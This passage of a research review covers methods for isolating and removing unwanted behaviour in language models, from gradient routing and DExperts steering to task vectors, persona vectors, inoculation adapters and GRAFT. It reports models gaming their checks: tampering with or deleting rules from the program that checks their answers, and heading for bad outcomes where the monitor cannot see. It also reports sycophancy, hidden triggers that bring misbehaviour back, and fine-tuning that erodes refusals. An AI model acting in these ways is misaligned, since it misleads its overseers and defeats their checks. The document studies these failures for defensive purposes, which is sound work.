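The researchers trained GRAM at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the amount of training text along with model size. Its results were close to those of filtering at every size. As models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell, while the ratios on general text and on virology, the one subject kept, stayed high. This is probably because small models mostly learn general features of language, which a filtered model can learn from any text, while larger models learn more of what is found only in text on the removed subjects.

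Roland and colleagues note that the ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, but that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A company that moves to a larger model with its module off may therefore release a model with more of the unwanted ability than its previous one.

Larger models also appeared to resist relearning better, but this depends on how the researchers set up the test. They retrained every model on the same amount of text, about half a million tokens per subject. That was roughly a fifth of the text on the subject in the smallest model's training data, but only about 0.2% of that in the largest model's. A fixed amount of retraining text therefore has less effect on a larger model, but the researchers didn't test how well a larger model would resist an attacker with proportionately more text.

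The figures for the largest model are less certain than the rest. The researchers did only one run each at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and at 5 billion GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology with the module on. They attribute this to a change in how they combined updates from small batches. At smaller sizes, they had trained the model on extra virology text to compensate for a weakness in the old procedure. They did not reduce the extra text when they fixed that weakness.

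### From virology to hate speech

These experiments removed a language, story topics and technical subjects, but not hate speech. In each case, the unwanted text had distinctive words or facts. Some hate speech also has distinctive words, particularly text full of slurs or the private vocabulary of an extremist forum. A module would probably absorb unlabelled posts of this kind well.

Politely worded hatred is a harder case. The best detector in Dinan and colleagues' test found about half of the unsafe chat messages, close to the share labelled in the GRAM experiment, but detectors don't miss messages at random. They find slurs and miss insinuations. The module would then learn from slurs, and whether it also absorbed insinuations would depend on how much the two have in common inside the model. The "California" result and the 20 virology words suggest that absorption extends somewhat beyond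 the labelled data. Nobody has measured whether it extends from slurs to a polite argument for taking away a group's right to vote.

Hateful text wrongly labelled as wanted is more dangerous than hateful text with no label. Under SGTM's rules, the model predicts text labelled as wanted with the module off, so everything it learns from a mislabelled hateful page goes into the parameters that stay. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda for such methods, gives the same warning about training the reduced model on supposedly clean text. The Spanish test did not cover this case, because all the missed stories went into the unlabelled group. A developer could reduce the risk by labelling as wanted only text from very safe sources. SGTM needs few such labels, and on Wikipedia it was enough to label a tenth of the non-biology text.

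The main results for language models also measure only loss on existing text, and no experiment measured how often a model produces something harmful. The evidence covers only pretraining, but companies go on to train their models to follow instructions and hold conversations, which changes the shared parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* leaves open whether this later training would strengthen or weaken the separation between the core and the modules. If the training conversations contained abuse, for example to teach the model to respond to it calmly, the core could learn some of what the module was meant to hold.

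Users can also supply what the model lacks. A reader of the forum summary by Roland and colleagues asked whether GRAM remains useful once models can work out missing knowledge or take it from the prompt. The reply was that a company can monitor prompts to a model it runs itself, and that having to supply a great deal of virology still hinders an attacker. This defence is weaker for hate speech, because a capable model may need only a few examples in the prompt to continue in the same style.

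In July 2026 Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, wrote that it had not used GRAM in any of its production models and was not sure it ever would. Since then, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has applied gradient routing to models' behaviour rather than their knowledge of particular subjects, so far only in small models.

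## Experiments that measure toxic output

The removal experiments described so far did not measure how toxic the models' output was. Other researchers have, but few of them deleted a module. In the best-known method, the developer keeps a toxic model running and uses it to steer another model away from abusive text.

### Scoring what a model writes

The usual test comes from Gehman and colleagues' *RealToxicityPrompts*. Researchers give a model the opening of a sentence from the web and have it write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each. A classifier, usually Perspective API, scores every continuation for toxicity. Researchers report the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all openings, and the share of openings for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more.

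Both figures describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they make the output look much more toxic than what a user would typically see. If each continuation independently had a 1% chance of being toxic, 22% of openings (1 − 0.99²⁵) would produce at least one toxic continuation.

Most studies also check that the output is still fluent by having a larger model calculate its perplexity. A high value suggests garbled text rather than successful removal of the toxic behaviour.

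### Steering away from a toxic model

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combined three complete language models. The base model was GPT-2 Large. They fine-tuned a second model, the expert, on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. A third, the anti-expert, trained on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. To choose the next word, the system computes

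new probability ∝ P × (P⁺ ÷ P⁻)^α

where P, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities from the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The constant α sets the strength of the steering, and the main experiments used α = 2.

Take an opening from the paper, "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", and suppose that only three words can follow. (The probabilities are invented.)

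| Next word | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | P × (P⁺ ÷ P⁻)² | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.07 |
| his | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.200 | 0.68 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.450 | 0.25 |

The system is now far more likely to write that he grabbed his coat than that he grabbed her. None of the three words is offensive, so a list of banned words would not have helped. Before the calculation, the system discards words to which the base model assigns a very low probability, because a large ratio could otherwise promote a word that makes no sense.

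Gururangan and colleagues wanted to switch a harmful expert off, whereas DExperts works only while the toxic model is on. DExperts suppresses toxic output but removes nothing from the base model. A user who controls the system could make α negative and steer the output towards abuse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use the technique to generate hateful text.

They tested the method on 10,000 non-toxic openings.

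| Method | Average highest toxicity score | Openings with a toxic continuation | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 0.53 | 52% | 25 |
| Expert alone | 0.49 | 46% | 41 |
| GPT-2 trained further on the least toxic 2% of web text | 0.43 | 36% | 31 |
| Steering with the anti-expert only | 0.35 | 19% | 52 |
| Steering with both | 0.31 | 13% | 32 |

The expert on its own was barely less toxic than GPT-2, so most of the benefit came from the contrast with the toxic anti-expert. This supports one argument for modular models, that toxic text can be worth training on if developers keep what the model learns from it separate. Steering with the anti-expert alone also worked, but the writing became less fluent and more repetitive.

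Human raters found a smaller difference, as expected, because they compared single continuations and most of what either model writes is harmless. Given one continuation from each model, they judged the steered model's to be less toxic 10 percentage points more often than they judged GPT-2's to be. The continuations were equally fluent.

The method also suits developers who need to adapt quickly. An anti-expert trained for three minutes on about 650 toxic comments reduced toxicity to roughly the level of GeDi, the best earlier method in the comparison. Liu and colleagues also steered a version of GPT-3 that they could reach only through OpenAI's paid service, which showed the 100 most likely tokens at each step. This reduced the share of openings with a toxic continuation from 52% to 11%. However, running the extra models made each continuation take between two and three and a half times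 as long.

### The replication in 2026

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and these results are now mainly of historical interest. Even so, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, used GPT-2 again to test DExperts on a harder kind of text. They ran GPT-2 Small with the original experts and generated one continuation for each opening. Steering reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to zero.

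That result agrees with the original experiment better than it seems to. If 13% of openings produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, the chance for a single continuation is only about 0.5%, assuming independent attempts. Perspective also tends to give lower toxicity scores now than it did in 2021. A test with one attempt per opening could therefore easily find no failures even if the model sometimes produces toxic text. Surana and colleagues also had to lower α to 1.5 and penalise repetition, because the steered text kept repeating itself.

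Surana and colleagues' harder test used ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. The hateful statements mostly avoid slurs. One example is the claim that most members of a group are poor because they don't value education. With ToxiGen prompts, 1.5% of the steered continuations were toxic. Some presented a stereotype as a statistic, some used neutral vocabulary to dehumanise people, and some were compliments that implied an insult. The researchers blame the anti-expert's training data, which consisted mostly of openly abusive comments.

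Their explanation is plausible, but they did not run GPT-2 without steering on the ToxiGen prompts. The unsteered rate might have been 10%, in which case steering worked well, or 1.5%, in which case it did nothing. The true number of failures is probably higher than reported, because they scored the outputs with Perspective, which often misses implicit hate.

DExperts slowed generation more than it had in 2021. Average time per continuation rose from 0.2 seconds to 2.0, and to 3.2 on ToxiGen. Surana and colleagues infer that the system needs more computation on adversarial prompts and still fails. But DExperts does the same calculation for every token, whatever the prompt. A simpler explanation is that they allowed 30 tokens on ToxiGen instead of 20, which by itself would raise 2.0 seconds to 3.0. The tenfold slowdown may also be partly avoidable, since three models of equal size should need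 only about three times the computation of one.

*DSCD* (2025) proposes a way of steering a model's output during generation that relies on the model alone. It criticises existing methods for using more resources and making text less fluent.

### Subtracting what toxic training adds

A developer can also use toxic training to change the model's own parameters. The method comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tune a copy of the model on toxic comments and record how much each parameter changed. The full list of changes is the task vector:

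task vector = fine-tuned parameters − original parameters

edited model = original parameters − λ × task vector

Suppose that toxic fine-tuning moves one parameter from 0.50 to 0.56. With λ = 0.5, the edit moves the parameter half as far in the opposite direction, to 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.47. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing different values on separate data.

They generated 1,000 texts with each version of GPT-2 Large and scored them with Detoxify, a different classifier from Perspective.

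| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random change of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

The random change had no effect, so the direction of the edit matters, not just its size. Gradient ascent produced no toxic text only because it destroyed the model's ability to use language, so a toxicity score needs to be paired with a measure of language ability.

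Subtracting the task vector adds no computation when the model is in use, and the edited model doesn't contain an intact copy of the original. Subtraction is still very different from removing a module. The task vector captures what further toxic training would change, and nobody knows how closely that matches what the model learned from toxic pages in its original training. Anyone who has the vector can add it back, and the test doesn't show how much retraining would restore the toxicity without it.

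Plain subtraction did much worse on a larger and newer model, Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*. In the first two columns of figures, lower is better. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, where higher is better.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | General tests |
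|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Contrastive decoding | 73.5 | 14.6 | 35.6 |
| Whole task vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Only the part unique to toxicity subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 to 34.7 |

Subtracting the whole vector cut the score on RealToxicityPrompts by two thirds, but it barely changed the score for implicit hate on ToxiGen and made the model less capable. Contrastive decoding, a method related to DExperts that steers by comparing two sets of predictions, also barely changed the ToxiGen score. Damirchi and colleagues took the figures for contrastive decoding from earlier work on the same model.

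They attribute the failure to the other things a model learns during fine-tuning. A model trained on toxic comments also learns general skills, such as how to continue a prompt, and subtracting the vector removes those too. Suppose the training moves the model 3 units in a direction that helps with any prompt and 4 units in a direction that produces insults. Subtracting enough to remove the insults also removes the 3 useful units, while subtracting less leaves some of the insults.

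The remedy is to find the useful part and leave it unchanged. Damirchi and colleagues collected other fine-tuned versions of Llama-2, including ones for physics problems, medical notes and questions about the Roman Empire, and calculated a task vector for each. This training was unrelated to toxicity, so any direction of change it shares with the toxic training probably reflects a general skill.

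To find the shared directions, the researchers treat each layer's changes as a table of numbers and work out which directions the table can affect. They project a direction onto those of the first task vector, then onto those of the second, and so on. A direction that all the vectors share is unchanged (a factor of 1), while one that belongs to a single vector shrinks towards 0. Similar skills never line up perfectly, so the researchers count a direction as shared if its factor is above 0.85, which for two task vectors means that the directions are within about 23 degrees of each other. They remove the shared part from the toxic vector and subtract only what is left.

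The gain on ToxiGen is large, at 47 points. However, the toxic vectors came from fine-tuning on toxic examples from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and the tests used other examples from the same two collections. The result is good evidence that subtraction can reduce a kind of implicit hate that the developer has samples of, but much weaker evidence that it can reduce hate from other sources, such as a forum with its own vocabulary.

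### Deleting toxic experts

In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) came closest to the original modular proposal by switching off parts of a model and scoring the text the rest produced. The model, also called Monet, is a mixture of experts with 262,144 experts in every layer. The researchers expected such small experts to specialise in single concepts, and some clearly did. One responds mainly to chemical formulas and another to the names of US states.

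Storing that many separate experts would take far too much memory, so Monet builds each one from two halves. In one version of the design, every layer has 512 possible first halves and 512 possible second halves, and any pair of them makes an expert:

expert (i, j) = second half j applied to the output of first half i

Each expert combines two halves, one from each set of 512, so 1,024 halves give 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. The router scores the two halves separately and multiplies the scores to get the expert's weight.

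Nobody labelled toxic text during training, so Park and colleagues had to find the toxic experts afterwards. For each expert, they calculated the correlation, across various texts, between how strongly the router used that expert and how toxic the text was scored. They switched off every expert whose correlation was above a chosen threshold. The table gives the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation and the average score on eight general tests.

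| Threshold | Experts switched off | After toxic openings | After non-toxic openings | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 93% | 8% | 47.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 91% | 7% | 47.9 |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 77% | 8% | 47.8 |
| 0.05 | 14.4% | 56% | 5% | 46.7 |

Switching off 4% of the experts made the model less likely to continue a toxic opening with toxic text, without reducing its general ability. Toxicity after harmless openings, which matters most to users who never asked for abuse, did not fall until one in seven experts was off. Even then, the model produced something toxic for more than half of the toxic openings. Results on ToxiGen were similar: the average score on hateful prompts fell from 0.64 to 0.50 with 5% of the experts off and to 0.43 with 15% off, while general performance fell from 47.8 to 47.3 and then to 45.5.

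Switching off the 1% of experts most correlated with toxicity had almost no effect, so toxicity in Monet seems to be spread thinly over very many experts. In a version of Monet trained on computer code, deleting the Python experts cut the success rate on Python problems by 30.6 percentage points, but on problems in five other languages by an average of only 1.1. Python may be easier to isolate than toxicity because it has its own keywords and layout, whereas an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words.

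Studies of ordinary networks also suggest that toxicity is spread out. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes it as distributed across layers. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) reports that suppressing the components most associated with toxic text lowered toxicity scores by less than 0.08. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), which includes tests on the 2025 model Qwen3, reports that a network can rebuild toxic text from the remaining components.

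There are two further reasons for caution about Monet. It selects experts whose activity correlates with toxic text, and some of these may help the model recognise insults rather than write them. Removing them could make the model worse at detecting toxicity, which a content moderator would notice but the eight general tests would not reveal. Switching off expert (i, j) also leaves the parameters of both its halves in the model, because each half is shared with 511 other experts, so relearning might be quick.

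Park and colleagues compared the reduced model only with the complete one, so a developer cannot tell from their results whether a toxicity rate of 56% after toxic openings is far above what a filtered model would produce or close to it.

### Editable stores of examples

Steering and subtraction both require a toxic version of the model. *UniDetox* (2025) points out that developers have to prepare one and tune the settings separately for each model, and that the benefit varies from model to model. An alternative is to keep the toxic text itself and search it.

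*Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) did this with two stores, one of toxic comments and one of non-toxic comments. For every position in every comment, a store holds the token at that position and a list of numbers that represents the text before it. Before the model writes each token, the system finds the 1,024 entries in each store whose preceding text is most similar to the text so far. It turns the tokens in each store's matching entries into probabilities, giving more weight to closer matches. The two sets of probabilities replace P⁺ and P⁻ in the DExperts formula.

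Suppose the text so far is "people like you are". If similar passages in the toxic store mostly continue with "vermin" and those in the other store with "welcome", the formula makes "vermin" less likely and "welcome" more likely.

On the same 10,000 openings that Liu and colleagues used, the share with a toxic continuation fell from 25% to 4%, close to the 2% or 3% for DExperts. The lookup added 77% to the time per continuation, compared with 212% for DExperts. The share also fell from 25% to 4% on the larger Pythia 6.9B, but only from 39% to 16% on OPT 6.7B, after extra tuning.

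The starting figure for GPT-2 Large was 25%, down from 52% two years earlier with the same openings, because Perspective's scores had drifted downwards. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore rescored the earlier methods' outputs or ran the methods again. Their 4% is not comparable with the 13% in the original DExperts paper.

They also built much smaller stores and used Perspective instead of people to sort the comments. Toxicity was slightly lower than with the full stores sorted by hand, which they found surprising. A likely reason is that Perspective also did the final scoring. A system steered by a classifier will naturally score well on that classifier, which can make the method look more effective than it is.

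The stores are easier to change than anything else described so far. *From One to Many* (2024), a multilingual follow-up, emphasises that developers can edit, correct or delete entries without retraining the language model. If they find friendly uses of a reclaimed slur in the toxic store, they can delete those comments. This immediately and completely removes their effect on the output, because the language model never trained on the stores.

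Pozzobon and colleagues tested whether Goodtriever could adapt to new kinds of toxicity by adding toxic comments about five demographic groups, one group at a time. Goodtriever did about as well as a version of DExperts retrained from scratch on all the comments at every step. A DExperts version trained only on each new batch did worst because it lost what it had learned from earlier batches. This is the best evidence that a replaceable part can be kept up to date as hate speech changes from month to month.

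But the toxic store, which the developer can remove from Goodtriever, is the part that reduces toxicity. Deleting it makes the output more toxic, because this restores the original model with everything it learned from the web.

### Detachable modules against toxicity and bias

*Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model* (2025) describes a small model, trained only on safe text, that developers can attach to several larger language models. The small model reduced toxicity in all of them with little change in perplexity, but moderate toxicity remained.

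In *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022) made detachable modules to reduce bias in BERT, an older language model that people use to classify text rather than write it. Each module is a set of small changes to at most 1% of BERT's parameters. Adding the changes makes it harder to work out a particular attribute, such as the writer's gender, from the model's internal numbers, and subtracting them restores the original model exactly.

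One of their tests used a hate speech detector trained on tweets. Such a detector can learn to associate African American English with abuse, so they built a module to hide dialect. To test the module, they trained a second classifier, called a probe, to guess a tweet's dialect from the detector's internal numbers. The probe was right 93% of the time without the module and 66% with it, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detector's accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.0% to 81.3%. A second way of training the module hardly worked, and the probe was still right 91% of the time.

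They also trained separate modules for gender and age. In the better of their two training schemes, adding both modules together hid each attribute about as well as adding only the module for that attribute. This matters for any design with several removable parts, because separately trained modules could easily have interfered with each other.

The probe measures only whether information is present, so it doesn't show that the detector treats anyone more fairly, for example by wrongly flagging fewer harmless tweets in African American English. None of the three tasks involved generating text. Such a module might improve the classifiers that score language models, but it would not make a language model less hateful.

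### What toxicity scores miss

Implicit hate is the largest gap in these tests. On Llama-2, two methods that looked successful on RealToxicityPrompts hardly changed the results on ToxiGen, which tests for implicit hate. A developer who ran only the first test would have missed the remaining implicit hate. Newer studies test for it more often. For example, *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two implicit hate datasets to test a method that alters attention heads.

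An average score can also hide a failure to protect a particular group. *DAPI* (2025) found that steering GPT-2 Large in a single "non-toxic" direction did little to reduce some categories of toxicity, because the examples used to find the direction were unbalanced. A method could therefore improve the average by eliminating swearing while leaving attacks on a small religious minority as common as before.

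Errors in the other direction can make a method look better than it is. Liu and colleagues warn that classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities or was written by members of racial minorities. A model can therefore lower its toxicity score by avoiding these groups and their dialects, even if it never insulted them. Liu and colleagues added human raters partly for this reason. Pozzobon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether Goodtriever increases bias against marginalised groups.

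A model can also score well by writing very little. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), a detoxified version of GPT-2 XL gave shorter continuations to toxic prompts, and sometimes ended the text immediately. An empty reply is not toxic, but it is useless to someone who has quoted an insult and wants help answering it. Perplexity and general knowledge tests don't detect this problem, so researchers would have to check whether the model still responds sensibly to people who write about hatred.

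The standard test also scores only short continuations of a sentence, without the text they respond to. It would therefore miss the harm that Dinan and colleagues described, in which a chatbot agrees with a user's bigoted remark.

### The missing comparison with a filtered model

None of these experiments deletes an expert trained on hate speech and compares the remaining model's writing with that of a filtered model, and no other published study appears to have done so. The nearest comparisons train GPT-2 further on clean text. After that training, GPT-2 produced a toxic continuation for 36% of openings in the DExperts experiment, and 1.8% of its texts were toxic in the task vector experiment. GPT-2 had already learned from toxic web pages, so neither figure measures how toxic a model's writing would be if it had been trained without them.

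In both experiments, the methods that used toxic text did better than further training on clean text. Active steering may therefore reduce toxic output below that of a filtered model, whereas deleting a module can at best be expected to match it. A developer who cares only about what users read might reasonably prefer steering, or use both methods.

Researchers could run the missing experiment with an existing design, GRAM or FlexOlmo. They would train a model with one module for labelled hate speech, switch that module off, and train a second, filtered model on the remaining text. Both models would then continue the same openings, some harmless, some abusive, and some hateful but polite. The same version of one classifier would have to score all the output, alongside human raters who know the dialects and groups concerned. Researchers would also need to train each model several times, because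 toxic continuations of harmless openings are so rare that chance could produce a difference between the models.

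## Fine-tuning with a detachable part that takes up the unwanted behaviour

A developer could collect hate speech and train a module on it. Flattery and cheating are harder to collect separately, because they come mixed with work the developer wants. An answer that overpraises a user's poem may also explain its metre correctly, and a program that cheats on its tests may contain competent code. Several researchers therefore try to separate the unwanted behaviour from the useful work during fine-tuning. They attach a part that produces the unwanted behaviour, train the rest of the model on the mixed examples, and then detach the part.

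The reasoning resembles the argument for absorption in gradient routing. If a model gives the next token in a training text a probability *p*, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful answer begins with "Sure" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.02. If the attached part raises the probability to 0.95, the push falls from 0.98 to 0.05, so the rest of the model should learn little from the harmful answer.

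### Security vectors

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, tried this on Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Their detachable part is an adapter, which they call security vectors. The method has four steps:

1. Train the adapter on 100 harmful questions and answers while the base model stays fixed.
2. Train it further while the base model's parameters also move towards the harmful answers, so that the adapter still works when the base model changes.
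3. Freeze the adapter and fine-tune the base model on the developer's data with the adapter attached.
4. Detach the adapter.

They then sent the model harmful requests, and GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating, averaged over three sets of requests. None of the original model's answers got that rating.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With security vectors |
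|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 23% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 55% | 0% |
| 10 examples of total obedience | 60% | 0% |
| Profiles of 100 invented people | 4% | 0% |
| Profiles and 1,000 harmful examples | 54% | 0% |

One of the three sets consisted of requests for hate speech. After training on 1,000 harmful examples, 52% of the model's answers to these requests got the worst rating without the adapter, and none did with the adapter. The model still learned all the invented profiles, and its score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 46%. After training on the obedience examples, it called itself an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" but refused to explain how to shoplift.

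The test with openly harmful examples was fairly easy, because those examples came from the same collection as the adapter's 100 training examples. The obedience examples came from elsewhere, so that result is better evidence that the protection generalises. The protection weakened when the researchers fine-tuned the base model with a learning rate of 0.005, five times the rate they had used for the adapter. Training a new adapter at the higher rate restored the protection.

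These results show that fine-tuning left the model's refusals intact. Llama-2 still had whatever it had learned about hatred in pretraining, and the results give no evidence that it lost anything.

### Persona vectors

The detachable part can also be a single direction in the model's internal numbers. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name persona vectors. To find the direction for a trait such as flattery, a developer has the model write answers with and without the trait and compares the averages of its internal numbers:

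*v* = average with the trait − average without it

During fine-tuning, the training program adds this direction to the representation *h* of every token at one layer:

new *h* = *h* + *c* × *v*

The constant *c* sets the strength of the vector *v*, which the developer leaves out when the model is in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the vector is applied during training so that the model does not need to shift in that direction to fit the data.

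Chen and Arditi recommended this preventive use because it preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested it on the two models Chen and Arditi had used, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on a larger Qwen model. They fine-tuned each model on examples of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) or hallucination (making up facts). Without the vector, fine-tuning raised the measured trait to between 89% and 100%. The table gives the trait's level after fine-tuning with the vector at the greatest strength they tried.

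| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 70% |

So the vector prevented only part of the learning, and almost none of it for hallucination in Llama. General ability changed little. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of runs as the researchers varied the vector's strength.

The vectors also changed how often the models refused dangerous requests, which a developer who checked only the trait and MMLU would have missed. On Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector cut the success rate of a standard set of attacks from 72% to 4%, probably because it counteracted damage that the hallucination examples had done to the model's refusals. With the sycophancy vector, the larger Qwen model complied with 59% of unsafe requests on one test, up from 42%, but did slightly better on another.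 Each figure comes from a single run.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) reports better protection against an "evil" persona, scored from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on strongly malicious answers raised the score to 92 without the vector and to 33 with it at a strength of 2. At a strength of 9, the score was 3.

The protection also reduced the learning of wanted behaviour. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model was meant to learn. Ordinary fine-tuning made 99% of its output uppercase. With the vector at a strength of 2, the figure was 51%, and stronger settings blocked the habit almost completely.

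### Protection without a smaller error

If an attached part works by leaving the model less to learn, it should lower the loss on the unwanted examples. Grant and colleagues measured this for persona vectors and for inoculation prompting, a related method. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt instructs the model to show the unwanted trait, and the developer drops the instruction after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change.

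The measurements fit this explanation for instructions but not for vectors. Instructions to be evil lowered the average loss on the malicious answers from 3.70 nats to 3.36. The evil vector at a strength of 2 raised it to 3.97. A random vector of the same length raised it about as much but gave almost no protection. With the evil vector, the loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, but protection kept improving at much higher strengths.

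Grant and colleagues explain this with the slope of the loss:

change in loss per unit of *c* = sum over all tokens of (gradient at that token · *v*)

At low strengths the slope is negative, because the vector supplies some of what the model needs to produce the malicious answers. Past the minimum, the vector supplies too much, so training pushes the model the other way to compensate, and this correction remains after the developer removes the vector.

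The vector can also reduce a trait that a model already has, whereas a model with nothing left to learn would stay as it was. Grant and colleagues took a model that they had already made strongly evil and continued training it on malicious answers. The model scored 61 points lower for evil when trained with the vector than without it. The instructions they used in the same test made a difference of less than one point.

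They also left out the vector and forced the part of the training signal along the evil direction to oppose the trait. After one pass through the malicious answers, the score was 0.5 instead of 90. But when they kept the vector and deleted that part of the signal, the score rose only from 24 to 43. The opposing push is therefore one cause of the protection, but not the only one. At least for persona vectors, the assumption that the model doesn't learn what the detachable part already supplies is an incomplete explanation.

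### Hate speech and hidden triggers

Adapters fit the assumption better. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter on an unwanted trait and froze it. With the first still attached, they trained a second adapter on examples that mixed the unwanted trait with a wanted one, then kept only the second. In most of their nine tests, attaching the first adapter lowered the loss at the start of training. A random adapter of the same size did not protect the second adapter from learning the unwanted trait, and an adapter trained on an unrelated trait gave much less protection than one trained on the unwanted trait.

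In one test, the training examples combined hate speech with writing in capitals, and Qwen2.5-7B was supposed to learn only the capitals. Inoculation prompting failed because the model had been trained to refuse instructions to produce hate speech. The adapter succeeded, although the examples used to train it came from a different source than the combined examples. This is the most direct evidence here about hate speech, but the test used openly hateful sentences that another model had added to ordinary answers.

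On average across the nine tests, the plain adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted ones than preventive steering did. Because the uncertainty is large, Riché and colleagues do not claim to know how much better their method is.

A behaviour that seems to be gone can also return when a prompt triggers it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained with inoculation prompting could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from their training. Riché and colleagues found that even telling such a model that it is *not* malicious could bring the behaviour back. Their plain adapter added no such triggers in three tests. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none, which they call weak evidence. Versions with a trainable gate, which adjusts the adapter's strength for each token, kept more of the wanted trait but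 left some triggers.

### Behaviours learned through rewards

In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, the developer can't sort the examples beforehand, because the model produces them as it learns. Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing in this setting with a very small network that moved around a grid of 25 squares. Reaching either of two squares ended the game. One held a diamond, which the researchers wanted the network to reach, and the other held a ghost.

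The network had one expert for each goal and a router to weight them. In the small share of games where the researchers could see which square the network had reached, they updated only the matching expert and trained the router to choose it. In all other games, they trained every part as usual. After training, they used the diamond expert alone.

This worked better than the alternatives even when the outcome was visible for only 1% of the squares. With 5%, it did about as well as the other methods with 30%. A network trained with a penalty for reaching visible ghosts learned to avoid those and to head for nearby ghosts when nobody could check. Training only on games with visible outcomes failed when there were few of them, no matter how long it ran. A network trained on a similarly small number of games, with every outcome visible, did eventually learn, so a shortage of games was not the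 cause. However, the two goals were easy to separate, and Cloud and colleagues warn that in other tasks the remaining expert might not behave coherently on its own.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to cheating by language models. Their method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to discard. A monitor checks each attempt at a task for cheating. If it finds any, training changes only the adapter that will be discarded. Otherwise, training changes both. For some of the training, the model runs with only the adapter that will be kept, so that this adapter can work without the other.

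The main test used Qwen3-8B and arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return both a solution and the program that checked it, so it could cheat by tampering with the checker. The monitor caught only the crudest trick, replacing the checker with one that accepts any solution. When the researchers penalised that trick, the model stopped using it but deleted one of the checker's rules in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. After the researchers detached one, it cheated in 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before training, and it solved more puzzles than the original model. Preventive steering and inoculation prompting reduced cheating less than GRAFT did, but inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT in a version where only half the puzzles allowed cheating.

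This result is little evidence of whether the discarded adapter absorbed cheating that the monitor missed, because the model was already earning its reward with the crude trick and never took up the others. Six toy tasks with a much smaller model are more informative, because in some of them the model kept using undetected tricks throughout training. Detaching the adapter removed those too. But in one task, swapping which tricks the monitor could detect left the model cheating about 60% of the time. For detaching the adapter to remove undetected cheating, that cheating has to resemble what the adapter learns from detected cheating.

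In the largest test, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and only a fifth of those had labels. The researchers then told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. It never cheated after GRAFT, but it cheated on roughly 30% of tasks after training on perfectly filtered data, and on about 80% when they trained both adapters on everything and discarded one. GRAFT also did better than a fixed inoculation adapter, so a part that keeps learning may have an advantage over a frozen one.

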